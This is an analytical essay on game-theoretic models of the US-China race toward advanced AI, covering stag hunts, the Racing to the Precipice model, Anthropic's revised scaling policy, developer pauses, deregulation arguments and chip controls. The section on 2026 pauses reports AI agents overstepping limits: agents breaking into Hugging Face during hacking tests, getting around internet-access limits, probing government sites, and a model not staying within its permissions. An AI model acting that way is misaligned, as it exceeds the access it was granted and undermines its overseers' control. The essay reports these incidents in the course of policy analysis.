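The middling governments accept this because they care most about doing the same as their rival, and they can predict from the aggressive message what the rival will do. Because they are not in the friendly group, there is a gap between the toughest governments and the peaceful ones, which stops fear from spreading. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

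Real governments probably would not follow such a strange code, but the result shows that talks can help in a stag hunt before anyone has signed or enforced a treaty. They would accomplish nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason it matters which game describes AI.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, presents a model built for this question. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is sure to develop AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries'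 payoffs fall by *c*, which covers disasters such as misuse, loss of control and war.

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game, if it is less. Despite its title, the report doesn't claim to establish which game they are in. In the stag hunt, the report's payoffs imply that the baseline pace is worth choosing if the rival's chance of choosing it is at least (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

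Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 1/4 chance of beating one that does. Accelerating then gains a country 2 on average, before the shared cost. If that cost is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect. If it is 3, each should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to do so, and if it is 8, that threshold falls to 1/4. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, similarly finds that adding accumulated risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

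Arguments for racing often sound like descriptions of a prisoner's dilemma, but some fit a stag hunt just as well. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes two claims. The first, which he calls the race thesis, is that trying to build a decisive AI is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if this provokes its rivals. The second, more common claim is that China would race anyway. Someone who accepts the race thesis thinks racing is better than any diplomatic alternative, so no evidence of Chinese restraint would change their mind. Someone who makes only the second claim assumes there is no chance of Chinese restraint. That assumption justifies racing in either game, but in a stag hunt, better evidence about China could overturn the case for racing.

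A Lowy Institute essay describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Because a catastrophe would hit everyone while only the winner would get the prize, the essay concludes that it is rational to ignore the risk. This doesn't follow, because a state that races is exposed to the danger it adds, and can ignore that danger only if its rival would create it anyway. The essay assumes this when it compares racing with "guaranteed defeat". The situation it describes could easily be a stag hunt in which both sides have already lost trust.

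Hunter Ash, a commentator whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, has a better argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, whereas a country can build nuclear weapons, hold its fire, and still retaliate if attacked. A country that held back from building superintelligence would have no way to respond if its rival secretly built it and kept it under control. He therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

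The post that quotes him uses a model in reply, in which neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins *W* or, with probability *q*, loses control and causes a catastrophe of size *D* for everyone. Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *q* passes 10 per cent. If catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, so Ash's figure fits someone who weighs the two equally. The post cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more.

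This is a good reply, but believing that the danger exceeds 10 per cent isn't enough to make both states hold back. Each must also trust the other to do so. At 11 per cent, a state in this model should still race unless it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. At 20 per cent, it needs to be 44 per cent sure, or 71 per cent if losing is five times as bad as winning is good.

The post and the RAND report also differ on the effect of fearing defeat. In the post's model, a worse defeat never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but in RAND's model it can, because a lower *B* makes accelerating more attractive even against a restrained rival. This difference comes from how each model defines restraint. If both countries hold back in the post's model, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses, whereas in RAND's model one of them still gets AGI first and the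 other comes second. The models imply that if governments dread defeat much more than they want victory, an agreement to go slowly would be harder to sustain than an agreement to stop.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind racing lead to a stag hunt (they call it a "trust dilemma"), in which both countries would prefer joint restraint even to winning, and each would race only if it expected the other to. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Rivals would then have good reason to interfere with any serious attempt to build it. An AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every army would also be especially hard to control. If its makers did control it, a few people would gain enormous power over their own country, which would threaten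 the democracy that racing was meant to defend.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states restrain themselves and 1 each if both race. The printed table gives 2 to a state that restrains itself alone and 0 to a state that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Their text implies that these two numbers should be swapped. With that change, a state should restrain itself if there is at least a 1/9 chance that its rival will too. This low threshold supports their view that checks on compliance needn't be perfect.

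An earlier example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with equally bad results. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought China was at least 90 per cent likely to do the same. The 1/9 threshold comes from assuming that being beaten is barely worse than a joint race (0 against 1), which people who hold the prize belief would not accept. If being beaten were worth −50 in the same table, the threshold would be 86 per cent.

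Their case also depends on governments wanting security above all. This seems reasonable for some governments, but others might want dominance for its own sake. Leaders who expected to control the superintelligence might see the concentration of power as a benefit. They could then prefer winning alone to joint restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma after all.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, give a different argument for seeing the situation as a stag hunt. They point out that one country's use of an openly released model doesn't stop another country from using it too, and they think the United States and China would both gain more from trade and from preventing dangerous mistakes than from working alone. This is plausible for commercial AI. It has little force against the prize belief, because two states that share a model still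 can't both dominate the world.

The stag hunt seems to better fit governments that think a race would be very dangerous and mainly fear being dominated. The prisoner's dilemma fits governments that think the danger is small or the prize irresistible. Self-fulfilling race beliefs are a problem only in a stag hunt, so people who warn about them implicitly assume that leaders take the dangers seriously. That assumption may be wrong, or may hold for only one of the countries.

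### What a single choice between two states leaves out

In a game where both sides choose once and at the same moment, neither can respond to the other. This is a serious limitation because self-fulfilling beliefs depend on B reacting to A's conduct. The answer changes if A chooses first, in full view. With the payoffs from the original table, A gets 2 if it races, because B will race as well. If A restrains itself, it gets 4 from a rival that responds in kind and 0 from a committed racer. A now does at least as well by restraining itself if B is at least 50 per cent likely to respond in kind, compared with the 2/3 chance of restraint that A needed before. A can no longer hope to race alone, so even a government that would value that at 5 has the same reason to hold back. This result requires B to see what A has done before making its own choice.

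Repeated choices can also help sustain cooperation. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. In the simplest version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Suppose that when AGI arrives, accelerating is worth 1 point more than holding back, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, joint restraint is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.11 points more per round than accelerating alone would. The required gain rises to 1 point at a 50 per cent chance and 9 points at 90 per cent. So a belief that AGI is close can undermine cooperation even if neither country's view of its rival has changed.

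Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This threat works best while AGI still seems distant, and it works only if each country can detect cheating. Oddly, accelerating does not make AGI arrive sooner in the repeated model, though that is the usual reason for racing.

The RAND model also assumes the same cost *c* whether one country accelerates or both do, which the paper lists as a limitation. One of its main conclusions, that a country will always want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, depends on this assumption. In the example where accelerating gains a country 2 points on average, suppose a second racer adds more than 2 points to the danger. A country that expected its rival to accelerate would then do better to hold back.

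Another simplification is that both countries see the same game. One might see a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma, and then restraint fails however much the first trusts the second. Or one might not believe in the prize at all. If China's leaders thought superintelligence was a fantasy, they wouldn't race to build it, whether or not they trusted Washington. But they might start if Washington's behaviour persuaded them that the prize was real.

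States also have more than two options. They can race a little by giving up some safety work for speed, or they can attack the rival's project.

Frontier developers also make many of the decisions at present, and several of them compete with each other inside the United States. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that governments set the pace of development and that companies follow. Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose a developer with the payoffs in the original table gets the benefits of restraint only if five rivals all hold back, and each is 90 per cent likely to, independently of the others. The chance that all five will is about 59 per cent, which is below the 2/3 it needs, so it should race even though it would hold back if it faced any one of them alone.

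## What do developers and governments do differently when they expect a single winner?

In the games so far, each side either races or holds back. An AI company also makes smaller choices all the time, such as whether to test a model for another month or release it now. A developer that expects a single winner has a reason to test less, spend more and publish less, and its government has a reason to allow this. Ordinary commercial competition gives companies many of the same reasons, so telling which changes come from the belief in a single winner takes some care.

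### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

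A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. How much ability matters compared with risk-taking is measured by μ. If μ is small, skimping on safety is an easy way to win.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*. To find it, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

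- **The gain.** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* whenever it wins instead of a rival. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- **The loss.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

No team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). Since *s* can't exceed 1, the teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least *ne*.

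With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The first two cases involve the same technology and differ only in how bad each team thinks the other's victory would be. That judgment depends partly on values and partly on beliefs. A company that expects to lose some customers if it comes second has low enmity. Arbel and Tokson report that JD Vance, the US vice president, has worried that if America pauses, its people could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Someone who believes that has high enmity. Teams choose their precautions according to what they think is at stake, so the prize belief can make AI more dangerous even if it is false.

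In this model, a mistaken belief about the rival does less lasting damage than one about the prize. The paper solves only for the equilibrium, but its payoffs also imply a team's best response to any safety level it expects from its rival. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team that expects its rival to take no precautions should choose a safety level of about 0.33. If the rival sees this, its best response is 0.44, to which the first team's best response is 0.48, and both soon return to the equilibrium of 0.5. So if the teams can watch each other, a false alarm about a reckless rival wears off, unlike in a stag hunt. A false belief about the prize doesn't wear off, because nothing the rival does would correct it.

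In the paper's model, information about capabilities can raise the risk. When there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the same level that teams choose when they don't know any capabilities, including their own. Every weaker team chooses a lower level.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead. With a lead of Δ over the runner-up, it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks. For two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

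| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true now, because public tests rank the leading AI models every few weeks. The top model usually keeps its place for less than two months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, competition is dangerous when developers are close together and everyone can see that they are.

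These percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody can measure μ, and the model assumes that each added unit of safety slows development by the same amount. It also leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who dislike dangerous products. But it does predict that developers will take fewer precautions when they fear a rival's victory and the rival is close, and that prediction can be compared with what developers have done.

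### Anthropic's promise to pause

One company's safety policy changed in roughly the way the model predicts. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, set out the protections it would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this with commitments that depend on its competitors:

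- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

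The list contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in the model. The first commitment might rarely apply, because the lead changes so quickly.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it said, the least careful would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid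 slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

This is good evidence that belief in a race changed a developer's promises, though the rivals were other companies rather than China. It is weaker evidence that the developer's behaviour changed, because the old promise was less firm than it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the rewrite defended it by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The same person accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

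The change might help produce the recklessness it was meant to prepare for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. In a stag hunt, such a loss of trust can be enough to start a race. A promise to be careful if everyone else is careful does suit a stag hunt, but it works only if rivals believe it and each side can check on the other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. In July 2026 Anthropic issued a fourth update to the rewritten policy, which still had an appendix on competitors.

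### What happened when developers paused

The two leading American developers paused several times in the second half of 2026. Developers would hardly ever pause if they believed that a delay of a few weeks meant permanent defeat.

While being tested for hacking ability in July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned run of that type of training until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

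OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links this pause to incidents during the summer. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

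On 30 November Anthropic went further by pausing the general release of new frontier models and delaying the start of its next training run by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. The company said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. It planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft.

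OpenAI paused and still held second place on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-November. Investors don't seem to have thought Anthropic's delay disastrous either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A single rise in a share price proves little, but one would expect the price to fall if shareholders thought a six-week delay could decide the race.

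The pauses are evidence against a simple version of the race story in which competition overrides every concern about safety. They don't refute the race model, which allows for considerable caution when enmity is moderate, and American executives may not see a victory by another American company as a disaster. For someone who believes in the prize, the pauses were also a small setback compared with losing it. Six weeks is slightly less than the usual stay at the top of the capability rankings. Several of the pauses also followed embarrassing failures, which gave the companies legal reasons to stop as well as commercial ones, since an AI system that ignores the limits of its task is hard to sell.

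Expecting a single winner seems to affect how much developers are willing to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He could therefore accept a six-week delay but would have trouble accepting one long enough for China to take the lead.

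Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is his own experience. One company may have copied the other's pause, or each may have responded separately to similar accidents. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

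### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments can influence a model's safety by deciding which precautions to require. In the United States, the race with China has become a standard argument for requiring fewer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win.

Politicians and companies have made the argument repeatedly. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. In their advice to the White House that year, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. In September 2026 Mike Johnson warned that rushed rules would lose the race, after a group of Democrats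 asked him to delay a congressional recess to pass AI safeguards, according to CBS News. A few days earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came closest to stating the model's trade-off in an order to bring AI into military systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

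Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects all of them.

He disputes the claim that speed produces a lasting lead, replying that the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a good objection if AI keeps improving at an ordinary pace, but it won't persuade anyone who expects an intelligence explosion.

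Johnson's argument assumes that regulation slows developers down a lot. Abiri thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness, and AI may be different. A compulsory six-month pause would delay developers much more than a duty to report test results, so Johnson's argument is much more convincing against the pause.

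**The extra speed makes the country safer overall.** Abiri argues that racing spreads dangerous abilities to enemies and makes it more likely that someone will deploy an uncontrollable system. Someone with high enough enmity could accept this and still want to race because they would think defeat was worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, which is higher than the model allows.

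The argument has had mixed results. Shortly after taking office in 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. But Congress did not enact the ten-year ban on state rules, and GovAI describes laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on companies' own safety frameworks. In September 2026 Trump signed an agreement under which leading AI companies promised to police themselves. The agreement is considerably weaker than a law, but a government that thought every precaution helped China would probably not have signed it.

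Many people who use the race argument might oppose regulation even without a foreign rival. The argument's effect is easiest to identify among people who would otherwise favour safety rules, but there is little public evidence on how many of them it has persuaded.

### Can a large lead buy time for safety?

Some people want the United States to race because they worry about dangerous AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the leader could give up part of its advantage to slow down at the most dangerous moment and do extra work on alignment, but without a lead it could not slow down without losing. CBS News reports that in September 2026 Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible for the "breathing room" it would give them.

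The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives the winner a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives it 0.6. But capabilities in the model are fixed from the start, so it leaves out the effort of gaining a bigger lead. In reality a country would have to race to gain one, which uses up time it could have spent on safety.

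Suppose the United States, at an ordinary pace, could build superintelligence in five years, and China three months later. If the United States races, it gets there in three years. China speeds up in response and copies some of what it sees, so it gets there in four. The American lead has grown from three months to a year. But if the United States spends its whole lead on safety, it has four years in total before China catches up, instead of the five and a quarter it would have had without the race. The time available for safety depends on when the rival arrives, so racing helps only if it delays the rival.

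Export controls might cause such a delay. Faster American progress probably wouldn't, and could have the opposite effect. OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length before answering works when it released o1 in September 2024, though it revealed little about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this to argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

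Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that not all months are equally valuable. Researchers might learn more about controlling nearly superhuman systems from a year of studying them, perhaps with the systems' help, than from several earlier years of theory. If so, a country could sensibly give up some time now for a larger lead later. How much time depends on whether safety research does become so much more productive near the end, which nobody knows yet.

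Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also doubts that the lead would be long enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would still use the lead to slow down if talks with China failed.

A country may also have a lead that no single company can use to slow down. If three American companies are all a year ahead of China but only weeks apart, none of them can slow down for a year without falling behind the other two. The national lead gives them time for safety only if the government or the companies arrange for all of them to slow down together.

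Even a government able to arrange this might not want to. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for alignment. They say he also assumed China would not start a preventive war as it fell behind. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

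These objections make safety a poor reason for a country to speed up to gain a lead. A lead still has value, because a country that already has one is in a better position to be careful than a country that is level with its rival.

### Does the prize belief explain the spending?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending. Much of the money pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

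Sums this large could come from ordinary demand as well as from a race for a decisive prize. Anthropic's sales grew 14-fold in a year, and every customer uses computing power. Companies have to start building the data centres well before those customers arrive. A company may also build more than it expects to need, because running short would send its customers elsewhere. This is a race for market share, and it requires no belief about military domination.

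Only the atomic bomb's military value could justify the cost of the Manhattan Project, because the bomb had no paying customers. By contrast, AI has millions of customers, and private companies are building its data centres.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour if demand weakens. A company that invests because it expects sales should cut its plans when orders fall, while one that believes in a decisive prize should keep spending and accept losses for years. According to Scripps News, a fall in AI shares had pushed the American stock market into a correction by the end of November 2026, and this could provide a first test. Until demand clearly drops, the investment figures can't show how much of the spending comes from belief in a decisive prize.

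Some AI spending probably stems from the belief that superintelligence will arrive soon. Executives who hold that belief should be willing to spend more than current sales would justify, and investors who share it should be willing to lend to them. But it is hard to tell from the published figures whether the belief accounts for a tenth of the total or half of it.

### What developers keep secret

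AI developers publish less of their technical work than they used to. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. By 2024 OpenAI was withholding the methods behind o1, and Anthropic later redacted material from METR's 2026 report.

Google's experience would be reason enough for any company to become more secretive, even without a race between states. Anthropic has American as well as Chinese competitors to hide its methods from.

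By contrast, outsiders now get more information about danger. Anthropic requires itself to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some redactions, and to seek outside reviews. According to Amodei, it has also begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A developer that thought only about winning would have little reason to do this, although openness may also help to win over customers and regulators.

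Nuclear secrecy was far stricter than AI secrecy is today. The American government hid the Manhattan Project from the public until after it bombed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made nearly all information about building nuclear weapons secret by law, no matter who discovered it. No comparable law covers AI research. Arbel and Tokson note that the most advanced models are stored in networked data centres owned by private companies, which are easier to break into than classified government sites.

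Companies also have trouble keeping secrets from people who can use their products. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The developers could then train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

As models improve, their security may become more like that of the nuclear age. Anthropic recommends that once AI can greatly speed up research, developers protect it against theft by even the most capable states, and it has promised ambitious projects to work out how to do this. A company could want such security because it believes the race has a decisive prize, or because a stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon.

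In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Secrecy wouldn't create that condition, because each developer would still know its own capability. Making public rankings secret would therefore correspond to moving up one row in the table above, from knowing everyone's capability to knowing only one's own. That leaves the risk unchanged at an enmity of 1 and raises it from 42 to 56 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. Secrecy can reduce the risk when μ is larger, so that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less.

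Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. A government that can't see its rival's progress or level of caution has to guess, and if it believes the prize is decisive, it has good reason to guess pessimistically.

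## Have American and Chinese moves in AI pushed each other towards a race?

A government that doesn't know what its rival intends still has to decide whether to be firm or reassuring. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two opposite mistakes a government can make here. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a student handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares them.

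In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival to improve its behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. The rival thinks its threats have worked, makes further demands, and doesn't believe the other state when it finally stands firm.

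If the spiral model fits AI, American limits on chip sales should make China's leaders try harder to build advanced AI, and loosening the limits should make them relax. If the deterrence model fits, only firmness will restrain them, and each concession will encourage them to try for more. A Chinese build-up after American restrictions doesn't show which model is right, because believers in deterrence can reply that it would have been bigger without the restrictions. Chip controls also take away some of China's means to build AI, an effect that neither model covers, so they could slow Chinese laboratories even while making the leadership more determined.

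The handout lists conditions that make firmness safer than concessions, and for AI, some favor firmness while others favor concessions. Firmness is safer against a state that wants more than it admits, but people disagree about whether China does. It is also safer against a strong state, which will probably credit its own threats for any concession, and when a concession would help the rival take more later. Conceding advanced chips would do this, because a country can use them to train models that help it design better chips and weapons. But conceding a legitimate demand sets less of a precedent, and wanting to buy chips and build up an industry is fairly ordinary.

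### From a Chinese plan to American controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. The State Council wrote in the opening lines that one of its aims was "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

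That phrase is common business jargon, though someone who believes in a decisive prize could easily read it as an intention to get there first and shut everyone else out. The plan's measurable goals look like ordinary industrial policy. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the State Council wanted an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. In 2024, a market forecaster expected China's industry to fall only slightly short of that anyway, and the American industry to exceed it.

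The plan's translators warned of its "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" in DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, but thought it also contained real signals. American defence circles were less cautious. Transformer describes a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest to the space race. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, said that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

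In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department cited China's military modernisation. Transformer attributes the policy partly to the belief that the AI race is winner-take-all, and cites an Axios report that Biden's officials made every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Belief in a race therefore seems to have changed American policy. It probably influenced the first controls less than later ones, because talk of a sudden takeoff and a decisive advantage became popular in Washington after ChatGPT.

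Werner describes several Chinese measures as retaliation. Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. The mineral restrictions are the clearest case of one government responding to another, since they gave Beijing leverage over the countries restricting its access to chips, but they did nothing to speed up Chinese AI.

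The fund does help Chinese AI, but it is harder to call it a reaction. It was the third of its kind in a decade, and Beijing had set up the earlier ones in 2014 and 2019, before Washington controlled AI chips. Beijing might therefore have created this one anyway, even though it was the Chinese measure that mattered most for a race. The measure that most clearly responded to Washington had little to do with a race.

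### DeepSeek as apparent confirmation

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI "Manhattan Project" in November 2024, commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the parts recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg may still have been right, but an influential official body had recommended a race without publishing evidence that China was racing.

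Two months later, many Americans thought they had the evidence. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. David Sacks said that it "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI. But Trump had rescinded the order the same day R1 came out, so the model was almost certainly not his reason, and Sacks was using it to justify a decision Trump had already made.

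R1 was also poor evidence of what the Chinese state wanted. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, writes that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before R1 made the company famous. He also thinks a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to make its models so efficient. If he is right, the controls helped produce the model that Americans then took as proof of a race.

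R1 did change Chinese policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* that Beijing came to rely more on AI for economic growth, encouraged its use across the country and kept pursuing self-sufficiency. Officials also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, and in February 2025 a group of leading Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The extra ambition seems to have come mostly from a Chinese company's success, which suggests that the two governments were not only reacting to each other.

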